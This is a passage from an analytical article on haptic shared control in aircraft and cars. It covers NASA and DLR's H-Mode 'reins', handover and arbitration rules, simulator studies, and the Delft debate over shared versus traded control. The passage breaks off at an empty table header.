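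Baltzer and colleagues use another measure, a "coupling valve" that sets how much of the final command comes from each party. In their example, the automation provides 30 per cent of the necessary steering angle on a tight rein, and the shares are nearly reversed on a loose rein. A claim that a car does some percentage of the steering therefore needs to specify whether the percentage refers to the effort, the angle or the outcome of a disagreement.

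### A silent stick or a gentle pull

NASA and DLR both wanted the human to lead on a tight rein, but they disagreed about what the automation should do while the human led. Goodrich and colleagues explain that in NASA's aircraft version, the automation didn't calculate a path of its own on a tight rein, and it sent no manoeuvre to the stick unless it detected an imminent conflict, such as terrain or another aircraft ahead. In the two-spring model, Ka was zero until the automation detected such a conflict.

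DLR was exploring a soft, continuous pull towards the path the automation would choose. On a tight rein, where Ka was small, the stick in its 2008 car simulator gently nudged the driver towards the lane and pushed back slightly if the car exceeded the speed limit. A loose rein, where Ka was large, used the same kind of guidance with much stronger forces, so the driver only had to add a little force in bends or to speed up.

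NASA's stick normally applies no force, so any push from it signals trouble, though the pilot gets no practice in sensing what the automation would do and first feels its guidance in an emergency. DLR's approach gives the driver constant guidance, which Goodrich and colleagues thought could help people anticipate the automation's actions, particularly where there was little room to manoeuvre safely. But a driver with good reason to take a different line, perhaps to avoid a pothole, has to push against the guidance the whole time.

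The vehicles may explain some of the difference. A car in a lane has one obvious path, so a gentle pull towards the middle of the lane is usually right. An aircraft in open sky could reasonably go in many directions, and without the pilot's plan, a system has no good basis for steering towards any one of them.

### Two modes or one scale

Flemisch and colleagues (2003) left open the possibility that tight rein and loose rein are the ends of a scale. If so, human and automation contribute equally at its midpoint. The team wondered whether to allow this equal split or make it difficult with a "teeter-totter" characteristic, which would tend to tip control one way or the other so that one party was clearly leading.

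DLR's tight and loose reins look like points on a scale, since they differ mainly in the strength of the force. NASA's look more like separate modes, because the automation follows its own path on a loose rein but has none on a tight one. The NASA design also changed the feel of the stick to signal to the pilot that the aircraft now had the locus of control.

The later car prototype mixed the two approaches. Its driver moved between reins by gripping the side stick more or less firmly, which feels continuous, but Baltzer and colleagues had programmed three discrete modes. Sensors measured the grip, and software changed the mode when it crossed a threshold. They set different thresholds for tightening and loosening, an arrangement called hysteresis, so that the driver didn't have to hold an exact pressure or keep squeezing hard to stay on a tight rein. Unlike in the two-spring model, where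 the driver's arm physically resists the motor, a firm grip on this stick is also a command that the software has to recognise.

There is a good case for discrete modes, because the same movement can mean different things. On a tight rein, a push to the left turns the car left, while on a loose rein in the prototype, the driver uses that push to ask the automation to change lanes or drive a little further left within the lane. Gradual stiffening cannot turn a steering movement into a request. Herzberger and colleagues saw this problem in a simulator where drivers could start a manoeuvre by pushing or twisting the wheel. At Level 2, where the wheel still steered the car directly, some drivers pushed too gently for the software to recognise the gesture and slowly drifted into the next lane by hand, without starting the automated lane change.

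Responsibility doesn't divide smoothly either. Torque can be shared on a continuous scale, with the motor supplying 43 per cent, for example, but it would make no sense to tell a driver to be 57 per cent responsible for noticing a pedestrian. The duty to watch the road needs a clear boundary that the driver knows about. Herzberger and colleagues describe control as a spectrum that designers can leave continuous or group into modes.

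### Conduct-by-Wire and the delegated manoeuvre

Conduct-by-Wire, a German concept for automated cars developed alongside H-Mode, keeps the driver involved in a different way, by having them choose manoeuvres such as a lane change or a turn from those available on a special interface. The automation then does all the steering, accelerating and braking needed to carry out each manoeuvre.

Researchers commonly divide driving into navigation (choosing the route), guidance (choosing manoeuvres and the path through traffic) and control (working the wheel and pedals). *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* (2014) explains that human and automation cooperate mainly on guidance in Conduct-by-Wire, and on both guidance and control in H-Mode. Flemisch and colleagues illustrated the distinction in 2017 with two people carrying a table. Both feel its weight and each other's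 movements, so they share control. A third person who only tells them where to put it is cooperating with them but not sharing control, and the Conduct-by-Wire driver is in a similar position.

An H-Mode driver on a loose rein also chooses manoeuvres, but keeps a hand on the stick, feels the car carry them out and can tighten the rein halfway through. In normal use, Conduct-by-Wire keeps the roles fixed, with the human giving orders and the automation executing them. This division is easier to explain than a set of reins. In situations beyond the system's limits, however, a fallback mode requires the driver to take over the steering and speed. The driver then goes from choosing manoeuvres to doing all the driving in one step, probably at a difficult moment.

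The gesture system that Herzberger and colleagues tested is meant to combine the two ideas. The car displays the manoeuvres it could perform, and the driver starts one with a push, twist or swipe on the wheel and cancels it with a gesture in the opposite direction. They liken this to riding, where the rider uses brief cues to start a complicated movement while keeping steady contact through the reins.

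### Changing the automation's share

The automation, like the human, can change its stiffness. In Izadi and Ghasemi's design, a controller predicts a short way ahead and repeatedly adjusts the automation's stiffness and damping to keep the wheel close to both the driver's intended angle and the automation's target angle, while limiting the torque between the two. In their simulations, the automation became less stiff when the aim was to give the driver more control, and stiffer when the driver's steering wasn't enough to avoid an obstacle. The simulations supplied the driver's intended angle, but a real car would have to infer it from the driver's behaviour.

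JTEKT, a Japanese manufacturer of steering systems, is developing a similar system for ordinary cars under the name Pairdriver. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* cites the rider and horse as its model. The driver can take over the steering without fully switching off the automation, which adapts its path to what the driver seems to want. JTEKT says several drivers tried the system in a real vehicle and could steer with less effort. It uses mass-produced steering hardware, which suggests that the metaphor has some use outside the laboratory. But the published system relies on something else to decide what kind of cooperation the traffic and the driver's condition call for.

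*Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a steering coach for racing drivers that has an adjustable level of assistance. At level 100, the motor is meant to cancel whatever torque the driver applies and add the torque that the automation has chosen, so the driver feels how the wheel should move but can't influence it. At the other end of the scale, the driver does all the steering. Full assistance suits a lesson, where the teacher should sometimes overrule the student. But it makes the wheel less like a rein than the two-spring wheel is, because the driver can't gain control by gripping more firmly.

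Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, define the level of automation as the set of actions the automation is allowed to take, without mentioning force. For example, if a system that intervenes only to prevent collisions can detect early that the driver isn't paying attention, a slight alert may be enough. If the driver doesn't respond, the system needs permission to brake. The amount of authority the automation needs therefore depends partly on how much it can detect about the human.

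Their method tests this before anyone builds the vehicle. A computer model of human thinking drives in a simulation, and software condenses its behaviour into a simpler model. The designers then treat driving as a game between the automation and this simpler model, and search for a strategy that avoids every unsafe outcome. If there isn't one, they refine the human model or change what the automation may do. Hajnorouzi and colleagues have tried this on a simplified driving scenario, with a simulated driver rather than real people. The safety guarantee holds only as long as the human behaves as the model predicts.

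## How control passes between human and machine

The 2006 NASA aircraft design has rules for when control passes between the pilot and the automation. For example, suppose an air traffic controller tells a pilot to wait in a holding pattern, a published oval path that aircraft fly until they can land. The pilot is steering on a tight rein and wants the automation to fly the pattern.

### Into the holding pattern and out again

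The cockpit display shows the fix, the named point that anchors the pattern, as a transparent vertical pole in the landscape. The pilot steers until the flight path marker, a symbol showing where the aircraft is going, rests steadily on the pole. The pole spans the altitudes that suit the pattern, and the marker's height on it sets the altitude, rounded to the nearest suitable step. If the steps were 1,000 feet, a marker at 4,130 feet would set an altitude of 4,000 feet.

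The automation then shows that it can fly the pattern by highlighting it on the display. The pilot accepts with a "yes" signal, which puts the aircraft on a loose rein. A magenta line appears along the path the aircraft will follow, and the feel of the stick changes at the same moment to mark the handover.

*The Naturalistic Flight Deck System* (Schutte, Goodrich and colleagues, 2007) explains how a stick can do this. When nobody pushes it, the stick rests at a neutral position. The automation steers by moving that neutral position, so the stick travels under the pilot's hand as the aircraft turns. Software also sets how hard the pilot must push before the stick leaves neutral, and how quickly the resistance grows after that.

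Taking control back is simpler. A firm, sustained input from the pilot returns the aircraft to a tight rein, while lighter pressure only adjusts what the automation is doing. *Haptic-Multimodal Flight Control System Update*, by Goodrich, Schutte and Williams, describes a 2011 version in which a moderate push changed the heading of an aircraft that was holding a straight track, and a larger push returned it to a tight rein. The pilot could also return to a tight rein by pressing a button, and pulled a trigger on the stick to say "yes".

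The scheme depends heavily on how the pilot moves the stick, so rough air could have made it impractical. *Update* summarises a test in a moving simulator, in which five pilots tried the basic manoeuvres with and without turbulence. Their ratings suggested slightly more work in turbulence, but they didn't find it objectionable. *Piloted Evaluation of the H-Mode, a Variable Autonomy Control System* also concluded that the interface stayed useful in turbulence and cockpit motion. Five pilots are enough to reveal an obvious problem, but a test that small could miss rare ones.

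Handing control to the automation takes more steps than taking it back, because a pilot who wrongly believes that the automation has accepted the holding pattern may stop steering, leaving nobody flying the pattern. The highlight and the "yes" make this less likely. The 2011 version no longer always required the trigger. If the pilot flew close to a displayed path and lined up with it, the automation took over. This saves a step, but a pilot who was only passing along the path has to notice that the automation has taken control.

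Earlier, NASA and DLR had explored what people expected by having a person play the automation. The participant and this hidden partner held electronically linked sticks, so each could feel the other's movements. Participants knew about the arrangement from the start. The researchers came up with three ways to hand over control after leading the vehicle into a manoeuvre: relax the hand, give a separate "yes", or do both. Relaxing the hand feels natural, but someone might also do it to reach for a map, without meaning to hand over control.

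### A vocabulary of five signals

Goodrich and colleagues list five signals for the aircraft: "yes", "no", "NO", "I am unsure" and "I want your attention". They compare these to the signals between a person and a well-trained animal. The automation's signals usually combine touch with sights or sounds. The researchers were still trying out stick movements and dedicated buttons for the pilot's signals.

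The meaning of the pilot's "yes" depends on what the display is highlighting. When the holding pattern is highlighted, "yes" means "fly that". At another moment, it might accept a route around traffic. If the marker points at several things at once, the pilot needs another signal to choose between them. In the 2011 version, a second button stepped through the options.

The automation requests a move from loose to tight rein if the situation becomes too uncertain while it is flying the pattern. The pilot cannot always decline. This closely resembles a takeover request in a car, except that the pilot should already have a hand on the stick.

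Schutte and colleagues added physical cues that pilots can understand without learning a code. The stick resists slightly when the pilot leaves a guided path, as if the aircraft were bumping over a kerb. Crossing another path feels like riding over railway tracks, and the stick pulls gently towards a possible target when one is near.

Because none of these signals can convey what the automation has detected or why it is uncertain, the displays have to show which hazards and routes it has recognised and where it will go if the pilot does nothing.

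### Hazards on a tight and a loose rein

Arbitration is the set of rules that determine whether the human's or the automation's intended action prevails when the two differ. Suppose another aircraft crosses ahead while the pilot is still steering towards the fix on a tight rein. The automation alerts the pilot through the display and the stick. If the conflict passes a set threshold of severity, the automation pushes the stick, and the aircraft turns away unless the pilot resists. The pilot can also make a different avoiding manoeuvre, or push back and carry on towards the fix.

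If the same aircraft appears while the automation is flying the pattern, the automation offers the pilot a manoeuvre to avoid it, provided there is a safe and straightforward one, rather than steering round it unasked. The pilot can start the manoeuvre with a simple input and stay on a loose rein, or take back control with a firm input. If the pilot doesn't respond, or there isn't time to wait, the automation shifts to a more cautious course by itself.

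The offer takes a few seconds, but the pilot learns about the turn before it happens. The crews who asked what their aircraft was doing had lacked that advance notice.

### Silence at decision height

The controller now clears the aircraft to leave the pattern and land. The automation flies the approach on a loose rein down to decision height, where the pilot must either confirm that it is safe to land or break off. The automation moves from the approach to the landing only if the pilot gives a positive input. Without one, the cues become harder to ignore, and if the pilot still doesn't respond, the aircraft begins a missed approach, climbing away without landing.

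The automation flies the missed approach only if the pilot gives no input. A light input can select another manoeuvre that the automation can fly, and a firm one returns the aircraft to a tight rein.

When the pilot is silent, the automation can't reliably determine in the time available whether the pilot is content with the landing, looking at a chart, or unconscious. The designers therefore chose the response that does the least harm if the pilot is unconscious, which is to climb away. The aircraft can then usually try again, which it couldn't do after landing on an obstructed runway.

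The safety of a default action, such as a missed approach, depends on the options that remain. Schutte and colleagues imagine a larger aircraft breaking down on the only open runway while a thunderstorm closes in and the pilot's planned alternative airport lies behind the weather. Climbing away is right, but fuel is low, and other aircraft will be heading for the same few airports.

The same principle leads to different behavior when the pilot misses a planned turn. In the 2007 design, the aircraft stays on its current course while that is safe and gives loud, obtrusive warnings. If the course would lead into other traffic, the aircraft turns to a safe heading. The designers insist that this turn is only for safety, even if the new heading happens to match the planned one. The warnings continue, and the automation starts checking for signs that the pilot is incapacitated, such as a lack of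 any control input.

The automation has the plan on its display and could fly the turn itself, but that would defeat the aim of keeping the pilot involved, since a pilot who learned that the aircraft would turn anyway would have no reason to respond. The designers also foresaw that a pilot might silence the alarm by turning briefly off the path and then steering back. In that case, the aircraft would give a different alert and perhaps record the event in its log.

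If the pilot remained unresponsive, the 2011 version would eventually land by itself. Its designers thought such a landing should probably count as an emergency, partly to discourage pilots from using it for convenience.

Some evidence suggests that requiring regular action helps pilots notice when automation has switched off. *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, by Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, reports a test with 24 pilots that compared full automation with a simplified system. The simplified system released control at the end of each straight segment, and the pilot then had to steer onto the next one and pull the trigger. In one run, the experimenters switched the automation off without an alert. Pilots using the simplified system noticed after 26.4 seconds on average, compared with 117 seconds for full automation.

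The difference is large, though the statistics imply only sixteen runs and the times under full automation varied enormously. Pilots also had to detect the failures in different ways. Under full automation the aircraft kept turning in circles, and the pilot had to notice this while doing sums and watching for dots on a screen. With the simplified system, the trigger didn't work when the pilot next needed it. The result supports giving pilots something to do at regular intervals, but provides much less evidence about whether they benefit from feeling the automation through the stick.

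### When the pilot keeps pushing

On a tight rein, the automation may push the stick away from a hazard while the pilot pushes back. Goodrich and colleagues limit the strength of the automation's resistance, its duration, or both. Once the pilot has shown an "unambiguous and informed intent" to continue, the automation may resist less or stop resisting, because its information about the surroundings or the pilot's goal could be wrong or incomplete.

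A year later, Schutte and colleagues gave the automation priorities for working out its own course. Self-preservation comes first, followed by the pilot's immediate directions, the regulations, and finally the planned route. The pilot can still override the result, even though self-preservation ranks above the pilot's directions. In the 2011 version, the automation's "strength of will" could range from suggestive to dominant, and the pilot could overpower light or moderate forces.

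A pilot whose engine has failed may want to land in a field. Software that expects aircraft to land on runways would treat this as a descent into terrain and pull the stick back to climb, but the pilot knows the aircraft has no power to climb. The automation's resistance is a nuisance if it fades after a few seconds, but it could kill everyone on board if it never does.

A pilot flying at night might instead misjudge the aircraft's position and be convinced that it has already passed a ridge. This pilot also descends, feels the stick push back, and keeps pushing. The forces on the stick may be identical in both cases. The automation is right this time, but it still gives way, and the aircraft hits the ridge.

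The rule depends on the pilot being informed, but a force sensor can show only that the pilot is determined, not that he or she has understood the warning. A separate action would be better evidence of understanding. In one of Schutte and colleagues' scenarios, a small aircraft is waiting to take off behind a large one, and the automation estimates that the air is still dangerously disturbed. If the pilot tries to release the brakes, the brakes resist and a warning sounds. The pilot can override this "by some prescribed action", and by then should at least know about the hazard.

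There is time for such a step on a runway, but there may not be in the air. A pilot who has grown used to false warnings can also perform any prescribed action without thinking. Nor would the step save a pilot who hears and understands the warning but is sure it is wrong.

A needless detour usually wastes a few minutes, but giving way to a mistaken pilot can destroy the aircraft, which is an argument for automation that resists the pilot. But the automation of the time had trouble with anything unusual, including emergency landings. The right limit therefore depends on how often pilots who persist are right, and it should change as the automation improves. The 2006 rule was reasonable for machines that couldn't tell an empty bag from a chunk of concrete, but it is harder to defend for a hazard that the automation detects almost perfectly, such as a mountain on an accurate map.

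### The arbitration unit and coupling valve in cars

The later H-Mode for cars splits arbitration between several pieces of software, which Baltzer and colleagues together call an "interaction mediator". Its mode selection and arbitration unit selects which rein is in force. Other units determine the car's manoeuvre and exact path, and the coupling valve then combines the driver's and the automation's commands into one.

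The mediator tries to settle the choice of manoeuvre before the two steering inputs are mixed because, as in the two-spring model, an average of "left" and "right" can be worse than either. The automation scores each manoeuvre by whether it is possible and how desirable it is, and suggests the best. On a loose rein, the driver makes the choice. The windscreen display shows the path the automation has inferred from the driver's push, so the driver can correct a misunderstanding.

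The driver has the main say over changes of rein. The automation starts a change only when it can no longer cope with the situation, and only to give the driver more control. The driver can start a change by pressing a button or changing grip, and in an emergency can take back most of the control by steering, braking or accelerating hard. During a change, the screen shows two arrows and the stick vibrates at a quickening pace. A short burst of vibration marks the end.

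The software also checks that someone is there to take control. If a driver on a secured rein presses the tight-rein button without touching the stick, the car displays a warning and stops the change. Baltzer and colleagues call this an "interlocked transition". The car also makes a sound, because a driver whose hands are off the stick would not feel a vibration. If the driver does not respond at all, the design includes a minimum-risk manoeuvre, the car's safe default.

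Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the simplest formula for mixing two commands, which shows what a coupling valve does:

u = λ·h + (1 − λ)·a

Here h is the driver's command, a is the automation's, u is what the vehicle receives, and λ is the driver's share, between 0 and 1. If the driver steers to 10 degrees and the automation to 0, a λ of 0.7 gives 7 degrees and a λ of 0.1 gives 1. When λ is 0, the driver has no influence. In the two-spring model, a driver can always gain authority by stiffening an arm, but with a valve this only works if the software responds by raising λ.

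In very critical situations, Baltzer and colleagues' valve shuts off the driver's control. If the car is approaching an obstacle fast and the driver does nothing to reduce the danger, the stick gives a double tick, then vibrates and pushes back harder and harder. Finally, the automation disconnects the driver and brakes or swerves. A similar sequence, which they call a "virtual gravel trap", protects against leaving the road. A driver who steers towards the automation's preferred path gradually gets control back.

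This is nearly the reverse of the NASA rule, under which resistance fades as the pilot persists. It also couldn't happen in the same way in the 2011 NASA system, where the stick was the only link between the automation's planning and the layer that flew the aircraft. The pilot and the automation could each change course only by moving the stick, so each could sense the other's input. *Flying by Feeling* (Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) warns that overruling a pilot's inputs may lead to mode confusion, even with visual or auditory feedback.

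Taking control from the driver is easier to justify when a car is about to hit something, because braking is nearly always right and the driver has probably just not noticed. But a driver who sees that the obstacle is only a drifting plastic sheet is in the same position as the pilot heading for the field. Hard steering is supposed to return control to the driver, while the escalation is supposed to take it away, so the outcome could depend on which threshold the car reaches first.

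Twenty people aged 19 to 34 tried the prototype in a simulator. They rated the timing of mode changes at 3.95 on a scale from 1 (too late) to 7 (too early), close to the midpoint of 4. Baltzer and colleagues concluded that the transitions were robust, but that their speed and the disconnection scheme needed further experiments.

### Who leads, and do they agree?

All these rules depend on detecting whether the human is resisting. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015) developed a method for a lane-keeping system in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*. They multiply the torque each party applies to the steering wheel by the car's sideways velocity and average the result over a short period. The average is positive if that party is pushing the way the car is moving and negative if it is pushing the other way.

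For example, a driver who applies 1.5 newton metres to the right while the car moves right at 0.5 metres per second scores 0.75. If the motor is applying 1 newton metre to the left, the system scores −0.5. The driver is leading and the system disagrees. There are four combinations, with a small allowance for sensor noise:

| Driver's push | System's push | Cooperative state |
|---|---|---|
| With the car's motion | With it | The driver leads and the system agrees |
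| With the car's motion | Against it | The driver leads and the system resists |
| Against the car's motion | With it | The system leads, and the driver may be following or resisting |
| Against the car's motion | Against it | Passive: neither is producing the motion, which is rare and brief |

When the system leads, the sensor can't distinguish a driver who is resisting from one who is willing to follow. The wheel has to move even a relaxed arm, and the sensor registers the arm's drag as a push in the opposite direction. Separating the two would require measuring the driver's muscle force, which is difficult in a car.

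Nishimura and colleagues focused on a driver who wants to change lanes while the system steers to stay in the current one. If the driver persists, the system gives way, as the NASA automation does, by weakening its assistance. Once the assistance has dropped to 30 per cent of its normal strength, the system switches its target to the new lane and gradually increases its assistance again.

They tested this on a straight simulated road at 60 km/h, in two scenarios with five young men in each. Average deviation from the lane centre fell from about 34 centimetres without assistance to about 20 with it. A simpler system, which switched lanes when the car was within 1.5 seconds of crossing the line, kept to the lane at least about as well, but its torque changed more abruptly. Drivers still had to overcome the new system's initial resistance, and their peak torque when overtaking groups of cars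 averaged 2.3 newton metres with it and 1.8 without assistance.

The method infers the driver's intention from forces and movement alone, and the published algorithm does not check whether the new lane is empty. Unless another system intervened, a driver who had missed a car in the blind spot would feel the resistance fade and the wheel begin to help with the lane change.

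## Whether sharing control is safer than taking turns

H-Mode designs keep the driver's hand on the control, on the theory that a driver already holding it will cope better when the automation makes a mistake. DLR tested this in a simulator in 2008, and people on both sides of the argument still cite the result.

### Ten drivers and a bad bend

Flemisch and colleagues had five men and five women, aged 18 to 59, drive a moving simulator with a force-feedback sidestick. The simulated road was a winding two-way road, 3.5 kilometres long, with a 50 km/h speed limit. Each participant tried four levels of automation: manual driving, tight rein, loose rein, and full automation, which allowed them to let go of the stick. In some runs, participants also did a visual search task on a screen to their lower right, which measured how much attention they had to spare.

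Drivers completed an average of 6.6 search tasks in manual driving and 35.2 under full automation. As the automation did more, drivers reported less effort and the car held its position in the lane more precisely. Drivers also liked full automation, but they gave their ratings before seeing it fail. Frustration was low overall but was highest on the loose rein, because one driver had trouble with how much authority the automation had.

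At the end of each person's last run, the automation failed in a bend. The five people on a loose rein all took over and stayed on the road, though some strayed into the oncoming lane first. The other five, who were using full automation, all left the road.

Such a clean split is unlikely to be luck. If exactly five of the ten were going to leave the road whatever they were driving, dividing them at random would put all five in the fully automated group only once in 252 times. But we can't tell from ten people and one bend how large the difference would be on other roads. Flemisch and colleagues called the data preliminary, said it still needed a proper statistical analysis, and advised caution in using it.

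A larger problem is that the two groups differed in several ways at once. The loose-rein drivers had a hand on the stick and were using it, while the others were free to let go. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of feeling what the automation is doing from the benefit of having a hand on the stick. A group with full automation and instructions to keep hold of the stick would have helped separate these effects. Flemisch and colleagues also don't report whether anyone was doing the search task when the failure happened.

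In the 2008 paper, an acoustic warning signal marked the failure, but de Winter and colleagues call the same failure "silent" in their 2022 paper. If there was a sound, drivers using full automation knew something was wrong and still couldn't recover in time, which counts against relying on last-second warnings. But in that case the experiment can't show whether loose-rein drivers would have noticed the failure without a warning.

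The loose-rein drivers also had to work throughout, adding some force in bends and to speed up, unlike the policeman in the park, whose horse avoids the trees while he attends to other things. The result is evidence for giving drivers a small but constant share of the steering, but it doesn't show that they could have done another task, such as reading a map, at the same time.

### The debate at Delft

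For about ten years, De Winter and Abbink debated shared versus traded control in front of their students at Delft University of Technology. They published the arguments in 2022 with Petermeijer, who acted as a kind of referee. The debate covers only cars, and the only form of shared control it considers is haptic. Shared and traded control can use the same automation, so the disagreement is about how to connect it to the driver.

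Abbink starts from the premise that cars will need human input for a long time. He accepts that automation can drive in some places, but says that driving always and everywhere is very different. He points out that the major developers of "driverless" cars had to stop work during the COVID-19 outbreak because they had no access to test drivers. He also cites almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technologies that carmakers reported in the United States between July 2021 and May 2022.

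De Winter called this a caricature, replying that companies such as Waymo already had vehicles without a steering wheel and that Mercedes-Benz had a Level 3 system that let drivers read the news. Neither side's evidence is very strong. A count of crashes means little without the distance driven and a comparable figure for ordinary cars. The Mercedes example is weaker now, since the company dropped the system from its new S-Class in January 2026. A car with no steering wheel supports neither side, because nobody in it is sharing or trading control.

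The two positions are closer than they sound, because Abbink thinks traded control is the best solution once automation is reliable enough for the manufacturer to take responsibility while it is switched on. His argument is about cars whose drivers are liable when the automation fails and must be able to step in at any time. That describes Level 2 automation, which George and colleagues note is most of the driving automation on the market.

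Abbink says traded control has worked well for airlines because they select and train their pilots and put two in each cockpit, and because pilots usually have much more time than drivers to sort out a problem. De Winter answers that airlines automate because flying a precise path by hand for hours is impractical and wastes fuel. He thinks driving has more to gain from automation, since about 1.35 million people die on the roads each year, mostly through human error.

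Petermeijer objects to that last step. The law makes drivers responsible for controlling their cars, so as long as a car works as designed, the blame for a crash goes to a human. A statistic produced this way can't show how many of those crashes automation would have prevented, or how many new ones it would cause.

### Centimetres in the lane

Abbink's next premise is that a human and a machine steering together do better than either alone. He cites a simulator study in which drivers with haptic guidance strayed less from their line in gentle bends than drivers without it. They also did better than the guidance system did when the driver let go.

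De Winter accepts that there is an improvement but says it is small. On a narrow road, drivers averaged 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre when steering unaided and 7.4 centimetres with haptic guidance. On a wider road, the distance fell from 23 centimetres to 14 or 16, depending on the type of guidance. One study found that drivers were slightly worse at keeping a steady distance from the car in front with haptic guidance than without it.

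He adds that automation does these tasks better than people, so if neat lane-keeping were the goal, the car could do it alone. This also weakens Abbink's claim that the driver and machine together outperform the machine alone. The guidance in his example was gentle by design, so its performance when steering alone is a poor measure of what proper automation could do. Abbink answers that the main purpose of sharing control is to have drivers ready when the automation reaches its limits, and that the small gains in lane-keeping give them a reason to stay involved.

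That is a reasonable answer, but it means the case for sharing control depends on what happens when something goes wrong, which the many experiments on routine lane-keeping mostly don't measure.

### Seven kilometres an hour faster

People often use a safety improvement to get something else they want. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation. When ships got radar in the mid-twentieth century, for example, crews sailed faster, which cancelled some of the safety gain.

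Haptic guidance can have the same effect. De Winter cites a simulator study that he and Abbink published with a colleague in 2017, in which drivers averaged 105.7 km/h without steering guidance and 113.3 km/h with it. That is 7 per cent faster, but crash energy grows with the square of speed, so it rises by 15 per cent. The 1.3-centimetre gain on the narrow road comes from the same study, and it doesn't seem worth the extra speed.

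Abbink replies that designers can anticipate the problem. In the 2017 study, a version whose guidance faded above a certain speed prevented the speeding. De Winter says a speed limiter would deal with speeding directly. He is right, but a limiter would work just as well in a car with haptic steering. Drivers in another simulator study also went faster with adaptive cruise control, which is traded control. Both designs therefore call for caution, and the speed figures are a poor basis for choosing between them.

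### Does help make drivers worse?

Abbink expects drivers who keep steering to keep their skills. De Winter replies with research on motor learning, which has found that physically guiding someone's movements doesn't help them learn and may get in the way. He suggests that haptic guidance could be worse for skill than traded control, because the driver keeps switching between an ordinary car and one whose wheel feels different. He calls the opposite view "entirely speculative", but his own is nearly as speculative, since neither of them has a study that followed drivers for months or years.

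Wada (2019) makes a more hopeful argument in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*. People learn best when a task takes effort but they can still succeed fairly often. Wada proposes adjusting the assistance to keep the task in that range, so that the car helps with what the driver can't manage and leaves the parts the driver can do with moderate effort. In Wada's example, reverse parking, haptic assistance improved drivers' performance while it was on and left them more skilled afterwards.

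Robots that help patients relearn movements sometimes push the arm further off course, exaggerating the error so that the patient learns to correct it. Wada rules this out for driving, where the practice takes place in daily life. Parking is unusually well suited to training because it is slow, the driver can see at once whether it went well, and a bad attempt does little harm. A rare hazard on a motorway has none of these features. According to *Cyber Racing Coach*, earlier work on haptic shared control looked mainly at its immediate benefits, so there is little evidence about lasting effects.

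### When the wheel pushes back

De Winter's most practical objection is that the driver and the automation will sometimes steer the same wheel in different directions. If the automation starts to overtake while the driver means to stay in the lane, the driver feels the wheel pull the wrong way, finds it annoying, and may switch the system off permanently, losing its benefits. De Winter cites a study of production cars in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance, which applies such forces, less than adaptive cruise control. Discomfort was one of the explanations.

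Abbink says that the automation can learn from these disagreements. It can use each correction to learn something about the driver's preferred path, and adjust its own path to match. De Winter replies that no system will ever predict human intentions perfectly, so some conflicts will remain.

A display may reduce them. In *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, Vreugdenhil (2019) tested haptic guidance and a new display, separately and together, on 26 drivers in a simulator. The display drew curves on the road ahead. One showed where the car was heading, and others showed where it would go at fixed rates of turn, up to the sharpest it could manage. A curve turned red if it was about to lead off the road.

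Haptic guidance helped drivers respond sooner and steer with less effort. When they also had the display, they carried out the avoidance manoeuvre better and resisted the guidance less. The display didn't mark the obstacle or the automation's planned path, so the improvement seems to have come from showing drivers their own options more clearly. The study was a master's thesis with a fairly small group, but it suggests that some of the conflict De Winter objects to comes from using force on the wheel to communicate everything.

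Traded control has its own version of the problem. Petermeijer describes a test-track experiment in which the same algorithm steered the car under both designs, which makes it a fair comparison. The car's path passed close to a parked vehicle. With traded control, drivers took the wheel, which switched the automation off. With shared control, they could correct the car while the automation stayed on, but they had to push against it. Petermeijer expects both to be annoying, but drivers in this experiment preferred shared control. The debate gives no figures for the experiment, which was still a manuscript in preparation at the time.

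### How often does it all go wrong at once?

Abbink's main example of shared control in action is DLR's experiment with the bend. De Winter questions how likely such a failure is, since it requires both a driver who has misunderstood the system's limits and a complete loss of sensing just before a curve. When something like this happens, investigators study it and engineers fix the cause, as they do in aviation. He adds that the fatal crashes involving automation had other causes too, including a truck driver who failed to give way and a crash cushion in poor condition.

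Abbink sees those crashes as the predictable result of asking people to supervise a machine when they rarely have to intervene. Bainbridge and forty years of research support this view. But De Winter is right to ask about frequency, because a design that helps in rare failures may cause deaths in ordinary use. Comparing the two designs requires knowing how each performs when the automation works and when it fails, and how often it fails.

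Holding the wheel could plausibly keep a driver's mind on the road, but Petermeijer says there is little evidence that it does. After using a shared-control system for long enough, a driver might be "hands-on" but "mind-off".

### The emergency swerve, recalculated

De Winter considered a car that swerves by itself to avoid a collision, and estimated the number of crashes in 1,000 emergencies if the automation works correctly in 99 per cent of them. He got 10 crashes if the automation has sole control, 55 if the driver shares control with a strong system, and 228 if the driver shares control with a weak one. On these estimates, shared control appears much less safe than giving the automation sole control.

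The underlying rates come from *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020). The study put 48 people aged 20 to 30 in a simulated car travelling at 60 km/h. A pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered from the right and stopped in the lane, leaving about one second to avoid it. The automation then swerved left.

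In one group of 16 drivers, the steering wheel was disconnected from the car during the swerve, so they could feel the motor turning it but nothing they did had any effect. The other two groups had a connected wheel and could resist the automation, which was about three times as stiff in one group as in the other, in the sense of the two-spring model.

Each driver met eight obstacles that the automation handled correctly, and then one fault. For half of the drivers, the automation ignored an obstacle. For the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle to avoid. The collisions were as follows:

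| Steering wheel | Automation works | Automation swerves for no reason | Automation does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | 0 of 128 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Shared, stiff automation | 6 of 128 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Shared, soft automation | 29 of 128 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

De Winter's estimate is a weighted average of two columns. If r is the share of cases in which the automation works, w is the collision rate when it works, and f is the collision rate when it fails, then

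collisions per 1,000 cases = 1,000 × [r·w + (1 − r)·f]

For the stiff shared wheel at 99 per cent reliability, this gives 990 × 6/128 + 10 × 7/8, or 46.4 + 8.75, which is 55. His other two numbers also check out. He assumed that every fault was a needless swerve. Repeating the calculation for other reliabilities, and for the other kind of fault, gives this:

| Reliability | Kind of fault | Disconnected | Shared, stiff | Shared, soft |
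|---|---|---|---|---|
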